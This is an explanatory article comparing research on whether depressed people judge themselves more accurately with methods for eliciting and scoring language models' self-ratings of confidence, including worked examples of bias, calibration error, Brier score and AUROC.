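# Whether language models overrate their own work, and whether correcting for it makes their self-assessments more accurate

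## Positive self-ratings in people, and whether depressed people judge themselves more accurately

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to requests. People often ask a model to assess its own work, such as how likely an answer is to be right, whether a task is complete, or whether an action was safe. Any such judgement, in numbers or words, is a self-rating, and it can be too high. For example, a developer might ask a model to repair a faulty program. The model changes some code, writes that the fault is gone, and puts the chance that the repair works at 95%. When the developer runs the program's tests, several fail.

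The test results are the outcome against which the developer checks the self-rating. A single failure is weak evidence against the 95% rating, because a repair with a 95% chance of working still fails one time in twenty. The developer needs many repairs, each with a rating and an outcome. If the ratings exceed the outcomes on average, they have a positive bias. When the ratings are probabilities, this bias is usually called overconfidence, though psychologists have used that word for several things. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes between overestimating one's own performance, overestimating one's rank among other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are exact. Positive bias is the first of these. People overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and tend to underestimate it on easy ones.

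Two more terms describe how good a set of ratings is. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 70% of the repairs rated at 70% should work. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures, whatever their average level. A model that gives every repair the same number has no discrimination, even if that number equals the share of repairs that work. Discrimination can be perfect even when all the numbers are far too low, as long as every working repair gets a higher number than every broken one. Hoven, Lebreton and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review of 83 studies, also treat average confidence and discrimination as independent in people, so someone may be underconfident throughout and still tell right answers from wrong ones very well.

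The first stage of training a language model produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the opening of a letter, for example, it writes a likely remainder. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Users talk to the assistant in turns, each a single message from the user or a single reply from the model. Because turns mark who wrote what, a researcher can study self-ratings by placing the same piece of work in the model's turn, as its earlier answer, or in the user's turn, as something the user has brought, and asking the model to rate it in each position.

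Psychologists met the same difficulties with human self-ratings long before language models existed. Most people rate themselves somewhat too favourably. In several studies, many of them from the 1980s, non-depressed participants overrated their own performance but not other people's, while depressed participants rated themselves without bias but overrated others. Results like these led to the idea, reviewed in Bortolotti and Antrobus's *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism*, that accurate judgements about oneself are bad for people and inaccurate ones are good for them. Researchers have spent more than four decades testing whether depressed people really are more accurate, and have had to learn how easily a lower self-rating can be mistaken for a more accurate one.

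### The button and the light

The debate began with an experiment that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. It tested the theory of learned helplessness, according to which depressed people should underestimate how much their actions affect what happens to them. In each round, students with and without symptoms of depression chose whether to press a button, and a green light either came on or stayed dark. At the end, they estimated how much control pressing the button had given them over the light.

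Comparing how often the light came on after a press with how often it came on without one shows how much control the student actually had. If the two rates are the same, the student had no control, however often the light came on. People get this wrong because a light that comes on in three rounds out of four gives a student who presses often many apparent successes.

Across all four of their experiments, Alloy and Abramson found the depressed students' estimates surprisingly accurate, contrary to the theory's prediction. The other students made consistent errors. They overestimated their control when they had none but the light came on often or they wanted it to come on, and they underestimated it when they had some but the result was unwelcome. Alloy and Abramson described the depressed students as "sadder but wiser". According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, other scholars have cited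 the paper more than 2,000 times and generations of introductory psychology students have learned its result. Psychologists came to use the term depressive realism for the general hypothesis that depressed people judge themselves more accurately than others do because they lack the usual positive bias.

Amelia Dev, Don Moore, Sheri Johnson and Karin Garrett reran a version of the 1979 experiment in 2022, with a preregistered analysis plan. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, they recruited 246 online workers and 134 students, who each completed 40 rounds with a button and a picture of a lightbulb. In two of the three conditions, pressing the button had no effect, and the bulb lit up in a quarter of the rounds in one condition and three quarters in the other. In the third, participants had some control. Among the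 students, symptoms of depression had little relation to how much control they thought they had. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the original result. Participants also estimated their own scores on an intelligence test, and depression made no difference to overconfidence.

Alloy disputes that this work is a direct replication and, Jordan News reports, has several objections. The new team asked participants for estimates throughout the task, while the original asked only at the end. It measured depression ahead of time, so moods could have changed by the day of the experiment. It repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had given the weakest results. Its non-depressed participants also showed no illusion of control. The last objection is serious, because if the comparison group has no positive bias, the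 experiment can't show that depressed people are more realistic. But it doesn't affect the intelligence-test estimates, which are closer to what most people mean by rating oneself. Alloy also considers the popular form of the hypothesis, that depressed people see the world more accurately, "too broad and general a statement", and holds that the effect appears only under certain conditions.

### The pooled evidence

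A single experiment of this kind can come out either way, so the pooled results matter more. In 2012, Michael Moore and David Fresco carried out the first meta-analysis of the whole literature, combining 75 studies with 7,305 participants. They measured the difference between depressed and non-depressed people using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The result was −0.07, where the minus sign means that depressed people were more realistic. That is about a third of the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect.

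Moore and Fresco also calculated how far each group departed from reality. Both erred on the favourable side, non-depressed people by 0.29 and depressed people by 0.14. The depressed participants in these studies were therefore less biased on average, but still too positive. This is a much weaker finding than the claim that they saw themselves accurately.

Their results differed depending on whether a study had an objective standard of comparison, such as the programmed relation between button and light. Where there was none, the researchers had to decide in some other way what a realistic answer would have been. The advantage of depressed people was −0.15 in the studies without an objective standard and −0.03, or next to nothing, in the studies with one. Plausibly, people tend to take the more modest answer as correct when nobody knows the right one. Anyone who judges a model's self-ratings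 without checking the work may be tempted to do the same.

Another, much smaller meta-analysis covered only judgements of control, with 16 studies and 1,167 participants. It found that depressed people were more accurate, by an amount that depended on how much control participants really had. The newest and largest review, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), combined 130 articles covering 33,043 people. It found that depressed mood went with slightly less accurate judgement on average, by 0.09 on a scale very similar to Cohen's d, whereas Moore and Fresco's average was in the opposite direction. Both averages are so close to zero that the difference in direction matters little.

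The differences between studies are more informative than the average. Yeung and colleagues found realism more likely in tasks that involved control, required complex analysis or asked people to judge themselves. Distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression, in simple tasks, in tasks about something other than oneself and where the social information was ambiguous. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment* describes some of the experiments behind these findings. People in a depressive mood were better than others at spotting liars in video clips, but worse at reading the emotional states of people in recordings. The release emphasises the favourable findings, although the overall average was unfavourable. Yeung and colleagues also found distortion more often in studies that did not mention depressive realism,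 which could mean that researchers chose their tasks, or interpreted their data, with a particular answer in mind.

The hypothesis has not been ruled out for self-rating, because the 2026 review still finds some realism specifically in judgments of oneself and of one's control. But the button task supports only limited conclusions. In its best-known conditions the participant has no control, so the correct answer is zero and the only possible mistake is to guess too high.

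### Predictions that can fail in both directions

Forecasts of everyday events avoid this defect because they can be either too hopeful or too gloomy. In 1991, David Dunning and Amber Story asked whether depressed people are more accurate when they predict future actions and events. Their depressed participants made less accurate predictions than their peers and were more overconfident about them. People with a dark outlook can still be overconfident, because they can be wrongly certain that something bad will happen.

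A study of sports forecasts, discussed in the LessWrong essay *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, fits with this. Depressed forecasters strayed further from the base rates (how often such results usually occur), especially for rare events, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The essay points out that the original 1979 study made no claims about impersonal questions of fact, so this result counts more against the popular version of the hypothesis than against the careful one.

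A larger study from 2026 comes closer to the careful version, because its participants made predictions about their own lives. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study, in which Joe Maffly-Kipp and three colleagues recruited 372 adults with either very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms. Participants received a list of 40 common events, half pleasant, such as receiving a gift, and half unpleasant, such as getting a headache. They estimated the percentage chance that each event would happen to them in the coming month and reported which events had happened in the previous month. They did the same one month and two months later, so the researchers could compare the forecasts with what happened.

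People with few symptoms of depression expected more pleasant events than they got, and people with many symptoms expected fewer, so neither group was realistic. For unpleasant events, people with more symptoms made less accurate forecasts, but these were not consistently too high or too low. One weakness is that the outcomes were also self-reported, and a depressed person who overlooks or forgets a pleasant event will record it as not having happened. However, this would make their forecasts look less pessimistic than they were, so it cannot explain the pessimism in the results.

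Maffly-Kipp and colleagues also followed how people revised their expectations. After a pleasant event, participants with many symptoms readily raised their estimate for the next month, but by the third month they had often lowered it again. They tended to keep their revisions about unpleasant events. So even when feedback moved the estimates in the right direction, the improvement did not always last.

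### What makes a low estimate look accurate

If depressed people sometimes give better answers in the button task, it may not be because they have better judgement. Several groups of researchers have looked for the cause.

*Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) is the most direct test. It used psychiatric patients with major depressive disorder, whereas most earlier experiments had used students with mild symptoms, and it included a condition in which pressing the button did have an effect. The patients were less likely than other people to think they had control when they had none, as the hypothesis predicts, but they underestimated their control when they had some. They also believed that they had received less reward than they had, and they were no more likely than anyone else to use the correct method of comparing the two rates. Their judgments were accurate only when they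 had no control, because in that condition the wrong method and wrong information happened to produce the right answer.

Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, proposed a simpler explanation, that depressed people press the button less. People who press in nearly every round see many lights come on just after a press by chance, and rarely see what happens when they don't press. In the first study, 49 students tried to produce flashes on a screen by pressing the space bar. The order of the flashes was fixed in advance, so any answer above zero on the 100-point scale of control was too high. The average answer was 37. Students with more depressive symptoms gave lower answers, though the relation fell just short of statistical significance. They also pressed much less often, and once the analysis accounted for this, symptoms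 no longer predicted the answers. In a second study, with 198 participants, instructions changed how often people pressed, and mood then made no difference to their estimates. These results suggest that the more realistic participants were more accurate because pressing less gave them different data, and that anyone who pressed less would have done as well.

A third account concerns how people decide what to answer. Non-depressed people overestimate their control when the light comes on often, whereas depressed people show little or none of this effect. Allan, Siegel and Hannah (2007), in *The sad truth about depressive realism*, propose to explain this with the methods of psychophysics, the study of how physical differences relate to what people perceive and report. These methods separate how well a person perceives the relation between button and light from how much evidence the person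 requires before reporting one. If two people perceive the relation equally well, the one who requires more evidence will report less control, and so will appear more accurate when there is no control. In experiments that Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues report in *Depressive realism and outcome density bias in contingency judgements*, the effect depended on the length of the pause between rounds and on how often the outcome occurred. They concluded that it arises because depressed people take less account of the context in which the rounds take place, not because they judge more accurately.

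More than one of these explanations may be true, and none of them requires depressed people to be better at telling whether they have control.

That ability is called discrimination, and later researchers have measured it separately from average confidence. Moses-Payne, Rollwage and colleagues (2019), in *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms*, had 416 people judge which of two squares contained more dots. The program first adjusted the difficulty until each participant was right about 71% of the time. Without this step, a difference in skill could look like a difference in self-assessment, because people who do worse at a task have good reason to be less confident. After each of 60 decisions, participants gave the probability that they had been right, and they earned more money the closer their probabilities came to the truth. Those with more depressive symptoms were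 slightly less confident overall, though the relation narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence was no better at separating right decisions from wrong ones. Overall confidence was related about twice as strongly to self-esteem as to depression.

Two earlier online studies by Rouault and colleagues, each with nearly 500 people, found lower confidence in people with symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also found some evidence of better discrimination, but it was no longer significant after statistical correction. Other studies have found no difference in discrimination, and at least one has found it to be worse, so lower confidence is the more consistent finding.

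The result also depends on when people rate themselves. In the older experiments that Moses-Payne and colleagues review, depressed participants who rated each answer as they went were less overconfident than others, which looks like realism. When depressed patients instead rated the whole test after finishing it, they were about twice as likely as healthy people to judge that they had done worse than blind guessing would. This looks like pessimism, perhaps because they remembered their failures better than their successes.

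### From people to models

Someone who answers "I had no control" after every session with the button will be exactly right when they had no control and as wrong as possible when they had it. An experimenter who ran only sessions without control would take this person for an excellent judge, though they could have given the same answer without watching what the button did. Forecasts work the same way. Someone who expects all their plans to fail will have a good record in a bad year and a poor one in a good year, but because they expect the same of every plan, their expectations can never help them choose between two.

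If ratings are too high on average, lowering them all by the same amount therefore brings the average closer to the truth but leaves their order unchanged. This helps a developer who wants to know how many of a hundred repairs will hold, but not one who has time to check only ten and needs to know which ten. If the reduction is too large, or if the next hundred repairs are easier, the ratings will end up too low, as the forecasts of Maffly-Kipp's depressed participants did.

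The human evidence doesn't settle how language models behave, since models don't have depression and their self-ratings come from training. But it suggests three questions to ask about them. Do their self-ratings exceed the outcomes on average? If so, is that because the work is their own, or would they rate the same work just as highly if someone else had written it? And does removing the excess make the ratings more accurate, or only lower?

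## Asking a model to rate itself

A researcher needs self-ratings to answer any of these questions, and the ratings depend on how the researcher asks for them, as they did in the studies of depressed people. The researcher has to decide what the model rates, when, and in what form.

### What to ask about, and when

The simplest thing to rate is a single answer, such as "Canberra" for the capital of Australia, which can be checked immediately against an answer key. A whole task is harder to rate. An agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, may edit ten files to fix one bug. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether success means that the tests pass or that the user accepts the fix.

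A model can also rate the risk of an action, such as the chance that deleting a folder will destroy data someone needs. This rating is the chance of a bad event, so an optimistic model sets it too low. The outcome is also harder to observe. If the developer blocks every action with a high rating, nobody learns which of those actions would have done harm.

A rating given before the work helps a user decide whether to hand the task over. One given during the work can justify stopping early, and one given afterwards helps the user decide what to check. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success at all three points. According to *Last Step Matters* (2026), mid-task ratings predict the result better in coding than in long searches for information, perhaps because changes to files persist and make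 it harder to switch to another approach.

### Four forms of rating

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can derive a rating from these probabilities, or ask the model for one and use only the text of its reply.

| Form | Sample prompt | What the researcher records | Needs token probabilities |
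|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | "What is the capital of Australia?" | The probability of the tokens in "Canberra" | Yes |
| Probability of "true" | "Someone answered 'Canberra'. Is that right? Reply True or False." | The probability of "True" as a share of "True" and "False" together | Yes |
| Stated percentage | "Answer the question, then give the chance from 0% to 100% that you are right." | The number | No |
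| Words | "How likely is it that this answer is right: very unlikely, unlikely, even, likely or very likely?" | The phrase, usually converted to a number | No |

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can read its token probabilities. Many commercial services don't reveal them, which is the main reason researchers ask models to rate themselves in numbers or words instead.

Researchers usually calculate the answer-token probability by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. If "Canberra" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 0.36. Long answers therefore get low ratings, so some researchers take the geometric mean instead, here 0.6. Both figures apply to one particular wording, and a model that almost always names Canberra may still divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

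The probability a model assigns to its answer also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026, *Same Answer, Different Confidence*) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, and measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the first prompt, and overconfident in all 20 with the second. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, so a uniform correction could not have reconciled the two sets of ratings.

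The probability of "true" avoids the problem of wording, because the model judges whether the answer is right instead of producing it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False)). If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6, "False" 0.2 and other tokens the rest, the rating is 0.75.

Researchers can ask a model for percentages in several ways. They can ask for two or more guesses with a probability for each, as in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), or for a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question. Both methods make the model assign probabilities to the alternatives as well as to its top answer.

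Researchers have to convert a model's verbal confidence ratings into numbers before comparing them with outcomes. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and gives each a numerical range, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely". Without such ranges, researchers have to guess what the model's words mean, and the meaning can shift. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models assigned the same phrase a higher probability when it came with a statement they took to be true.

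*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared three of these forms on the same six open models. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of similar ratings. Averaged over the models in their normal chat format, the error was 0.29 for the probability of "true", 0.50 for words and 0.61 for percentages. These errors are so large partly because the models had to rate all four options of each question, and high ratings for the three wrong options increased the error. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) also found numbers to be the worst form. When the model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a numerical scale, where it nearly always chose the top value.

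### Where a stated number comes from

When a model writes "Confidence: 90%", it produces the number in the same way as any other word. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, describes how. After "Confidence:", the model assigns a score *f* to each number from 0 to 100, and the probability of writing the number *i* is exp(*f*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*f*ⱼ) over all the numbers *j*. The model then writes the most likely number or draws one at random according to these probabilities. The stated 90% is therefore different from the probability of the token "90", which may be high just because people often write "90" in such places. The calculation doesn't make the stated number match an internal estimate of being right.

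A model's self-rating can still carry information about its internal state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of three open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found a signal related to confidence at the line break just after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. When they copied the activity at that point from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain.

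So the rating can reflect an evaluation of the answer, but the evaluation may be poor. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated ratings to internal components that respond to the answer the model has committed to, and hardly at all to whether it is correct. Kim and Kang found a similar pattern when models rated ready-made answers. The models gave correct answers only about 6 percentage points more confidence than plausible wrong ones. On one dataset, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised confidence by 11 points.

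The ratings models give themselves also cluster on round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to training text, in which round numbers are common. In the two open models whose token probabilities they examined, multiples of five received over 90% of the probability at the point where the number appears. This fits their explanation, though they did not test it by changing the training text.

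The clustering limits discrimination because it leaves many ratings tied. A scale from 0 to 20 improved discrimination slightly in every model that Dai and Wang tested. Starting the scale at 60 instead of 0 made discrimination worse, because the models kept to the top of the range instead of spreading their answers over it.

Models do not always round their confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. GPT-4o always gave round numbers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 18% of the time. The models reasoned step by step before replying, and such chances can be calculated from life tables, so some models may have calculated a number while others gave a familiar one.

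### Asking about effort instead of confidence

A model can also rate itself on questions that don't mention confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) took such questions from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate situations. They gave 12 models 38 tasks from eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding other people. The tasks formed a standard set and a hard set.

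Along with its answer, each model rated its effort, understanding, ability and confidence from 1 to 10, as well as how pleasant the task was and how it affected the model's goals and self-esteem. The effort question was "how much effort did you expend" on the task. Models always rated confidence last, so that it could not influence the other ratings. The authors test how well a high effort rating predicts failure, without claiming that a model feels effort.

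Effort and ability were usually the best predictors of success, while pleasantness, goals and self-esteem added little. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random success gets a better rating than a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the best rating for each model, AUROC was on average 0.07 to 0.10 higher than with confidence, but that rating was chosen after seeing the results. Using effort throughout would gain less, since AUROC averaged 0.68 for effort and 0.66 for confidence over 17 overlapping types of task. Effort did better than confidence on tasks that require a procedure (0.77 against 0.68) and much worse on questions of fact (0.68 against 0.83), where more work makes little difference.

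Outside ratings of a task's difficulty predict much of what the model's effort rating predicts. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for these outside ratings on the standard tasks, the contribution of effort to predicting success shrank to about a tenth of what it was when they controlled only for text length. The contribution of confidence shrank almost as much. Both effort and confidence ratings seem to reflect mainly how hard a question is, and only slightly how well the model did on it.

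Effort ratings were also less optimistic. To compare them with success rates, the authors reversed the ratings and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how many percentage points the average converted rating was above or below the actual success rate for five of the models.

| Model | Confidence, standard tasks | Effort, standard tasks | Confidence, hard tasks | Effort, hard tasks |
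|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2.5 | −16.9 | +19.6 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +25.2 | −11.6 | +49.2 | +6.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | +16.8 | −19.3 | +56.6 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +10.2 | +1.8 | +34.0 | +8.5 |
| GPT 5.2 mini | +10.8 | +1.5 | +37.2 | +25.7 |

On hard tasks, effort ratings were closer to actual performance than confidence ratings were for all 12 models. On standard tasks, asking about effort overcorrected for three of them. Qwen's confidence was 17 points too high, while its effort rating was 19 points too low. Claude's confidence was almost right, but its effort rating was much too low. The average gap between effort ratings and actual performance on standard tasks is close to zero across the 12 models, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

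These gaps depend on the conversion from effort ratings to probabilities, which sets the highest rating that a model gave to 0 and the lowest to 1. If a model's ratings ran only from 2 to 6, a 6 would count as no chance of success, although the model gave no such estimate. An effort rating has no natural meaning as a probability, and a different conversion would change all the gaps. Discrimination does not have this problem, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

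The models also rated themselves before attempting the hard tasks, and could then decline to answer. Claude got 28% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35% if it first rated its confidence and 39% if it first rated the effort needed. Gemini hardly ever declined after either kind of rating, even though its effort ratings helped separate the tasks it could do from those it couldn't.

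### A procedure for collecting ratings

Since each of these choices can move the numbers, a researcher should make them before seeing any outcomes:

1. Write down the exact question, what counts as success, the moment of asking and the scale, and keep them the same for every task.
2. Try the prompt on a few separate tasks. If nearly all the ratings have the same value, change the scale before starting.
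3. Ask for each rating several times, with the model's random sampling switched on, and keep every reply. The spread shows how much a single rating owes to chance.
4. Log every refusal and every reply without a usable rating, together with the task it belongs to.

Missing ratings can change the result. In the study by Michael and colleagues, only 86 of 230 questions from a law-school logic test remained after data cleaning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore reports the share of usable ratings for each combination of model, dataset and prompt. If the missing ratings are mostly on hard tasks, where models tend to be most overconfident, leaving those tasks out will make the models look better calibrated than they are.

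## Scoring self-ratings against known outcomes

The standard measures need only a rating and an outcome for each task. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that most benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, already supply both. But they found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and OLMo 3.

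This section uses one example for all the measures. An agent attempts 100 tasks. It gives 50 of them an 80% chance of success, and 20 of these succeed. It gives the other 50 a 60% chance, and 10 succeed. The agent is far too optimistic, but its ratings are somewhat informative, since the tasks it rated higher succeeded twice as often.

In the formulas, N is the number of tasks, pᵢ is the rating of task i as a fraction, and yᵢ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

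### Bias and expected calibration error

The mean bias is the average rating minus the success rate:

bias = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The agent's average rating is 70% and its success rate is 30%, so the bias is +40 points. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the same formula under the name "calibration gap". A positive bias means that a model overrates its work on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model rated half its tasks at 90% and half at 10%, and succeeded at half of each group, its bias would be zero even though every rating was 40 points away from its group's success rate.

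Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling. The researcher sorts the ratings into bins, usually ten equal ranges, and averages the absolute gap between rating and success rate in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of tasks in bin k, p̄ₖ is their average rating, and ȳₖ is the share that succeeded. In the example, the gap between p̄ₖ and ȳₖ is 0.40 in both occupied bins, so the ECE is 0.40.

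Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.063 and GPT-4o had one of 0.085, but Claude's average confidence was 4 points below its score and GPT-4o's was 5 points above. ECE is never smaller than the size of the bias, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. When Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for ratings before the work began, the two figures differed by at most a point for all three models, so ECE added almost no information beyond the bias.

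A low ECE doesn't mean the work is good, either. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes, a model that is always wrong and always gives its answers a 0% chance of being correct has a calibration error of zero.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between rating and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A success rated 80% adds 0.04 to the sum, and a failure rated 80% adds 0.64. The average over the 100 tasks is 0.36, where 0 would be perfect.

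A model gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by giving the true probability of success. Suppose a task has a 30% chance of success and the model gives it a probability of q. The expected score is 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which equals (q − 0.3)² + 0.21 and is lowest when q is 0.3. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

A single Brier score mixes several things, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

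Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) (p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) (ȳₖ − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ (1 − ȳ)

The symbol ȳ without a subscript is the base rate, the share of all tasks that succeed. Calibration error is like ECE, but it squares each bin's gap instead of taking the absolute value. Resolution measures discrimination by how far the bins' success rates differ from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the tasks. In the example, the score is 0.16 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.36, as before. The equation is exact when all the ratings in a bin are identical, and otherwise is off by a small amount.

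*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive interpretation of calibration error and resolution. Replacing each rating with the success rate of its bin changes 80% to 40% and 60% to 20%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.20, and the drop of 0.16 is the calibration error. Replacing every rating with the base rate of 30% instead gives a score of 0.21. The resolution is the difference of 0.01 between this score and the 0.20 of the recalibrated ratings.

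Brier scores from task sets with different success rates are hard to compare, because the uncertainty term changes. It is 0.25 when the model succeeds at half the tasks and less than 0.05 when it succeeds at 95% of them. A model can get a very low Brier score just by working on easy tasks and rating all its work highly.

### AUROC

To calculate AUROC, a researcher compares every success with every failure and counts ties as half:

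AUROC = P(p of success > p of failure) + ½ P(both equal)

Pairing each of the agent's 30 successes with each of its 70 failures gives 2,100 pairs. The success has the higher rating in 800 of them, the failure in 300, and the two are tied in 1,000. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or 0.62, a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't measure whether they are too high. For this reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful in practice than calibration. That seems right for a user who has one rating and must decide whether to trust one answer, but wrong for the developer who has time to check only ten of a hundred repairs and has to choose which.

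AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. If the agent in the example also did 100 trivial tasks, rated them all 99% and succeeded at every one, its AUROC would rise from 0.62 to 0.91, even though its ratings of the original 100 tasks would be no better.

### Subtracting 40 points

The obvious way to correct a bias of +40 points is to subtract 40 points from every rating. The table shows the result. For comparison, it also includes a model that gives every task the base rate, and an easier set of tasks on which 40 and 30 succeed instead of 20 and 10.

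| Ratings of the two groups | Successes in each 50 | Bias | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 20 and 10 | +40 points | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 40% and 20% | 20 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 30% for every task | 20 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 60% | 40 and 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 40% and 20% | 40 and 30 | −40 points | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

The subtraction makes the ratings on the original tasks perfectly calibrated. The ratings on the easier tasks were already perfectly calibrated, so the same subtraction makes them too low by as much as the original tasks' ratings had been too high. AUROC is 0.62 on both sets of tasks, with or without the subtraction.

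The model that always answers 30% is also perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for choosing between tasks. Even its Brier score is only 0.01 worse than that of the corrected ratings. Several papers warn about such constant ratings, including *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together because of this problem.

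Real ratings can come close to this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared ways of estimating confidence in five small open models. In one, the models stated their confidence as one of five labels, which the researchers converted to probabilities. Another measured how often ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. On the 842 questions with complete data, stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but its resolution was only half as high, 0.032 against 0.064, and its Brier score was worse, 0.171 against 0.147. Its ECE was low because it stayed near the base rate, which was 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, the recalibrated stated confidence never went above 50%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the same explanation for the low calibration error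 of their models' ratings of how pleasant a task was.

### A test for whether a correction adds information

A researcher who changes the prompt, or asks the model to review its work, will often see the ratings fall. The question is whether they fell in the right places. For each task, let the drop be the old rating minus the new one, and let the gap be the average rating of successes minus the average rating of failures. Then it follows that

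new gap = old gap + (average drop on failures − average drop on successes)

If the correction lowers ratings by the same average amount on successes and failures, the gap between their average ratings stays the same, as it would under a uniform shift. If ratings fall further on failures, the gap widens. In the example, successes have an average rating of 73% and failures 69%. Subtracting 40 points from every rating leaves that gap of about 5 points unchanged.

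Suppose instead that the agent reviews its work and finds apparent faults in 50 of the 100 tasks, 25 from each group. It lowers its ratings for those tasks by 60 percentage points and for the rest by 20. Of the 50 tasks with apparent faults, 45 had failed, including all 25 from the lower-rated group. The new ratings are 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%, with 25 tasks at each, and the numbers that succeeded were 15, 10, 5 and 0, respectively.

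The average drop over all tasks is again 40 points and the ECE is again zero, so this correction has the same bias and ECE as the subtraction. But ratings fell by 27 points on successes and by 46 on failures, so the gap between ratings on successes and failures grew from 5 points to 24. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the Brier score fell to 0.16. Kaddour and colleagues used this comparison to test whether telling agents to look for bugs improves their ratings or only lowers them.

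Ratings can fall by different amounts on failures and successes even when a correction adds no information about which tasks failed. If a rule turns every 80% into 40% and every 60% into 0%, ratings fall by 51 points on failures and 47 on successes, because a larger share of failures started at 60%. Halving every rating instead produces larger drops on successes. Neither rule changes the order of the tasks, so AUROC is 0.62 after both. A correction has therefore added information about which tasks failed only if ratings fell further on failures and AUROC also rose.

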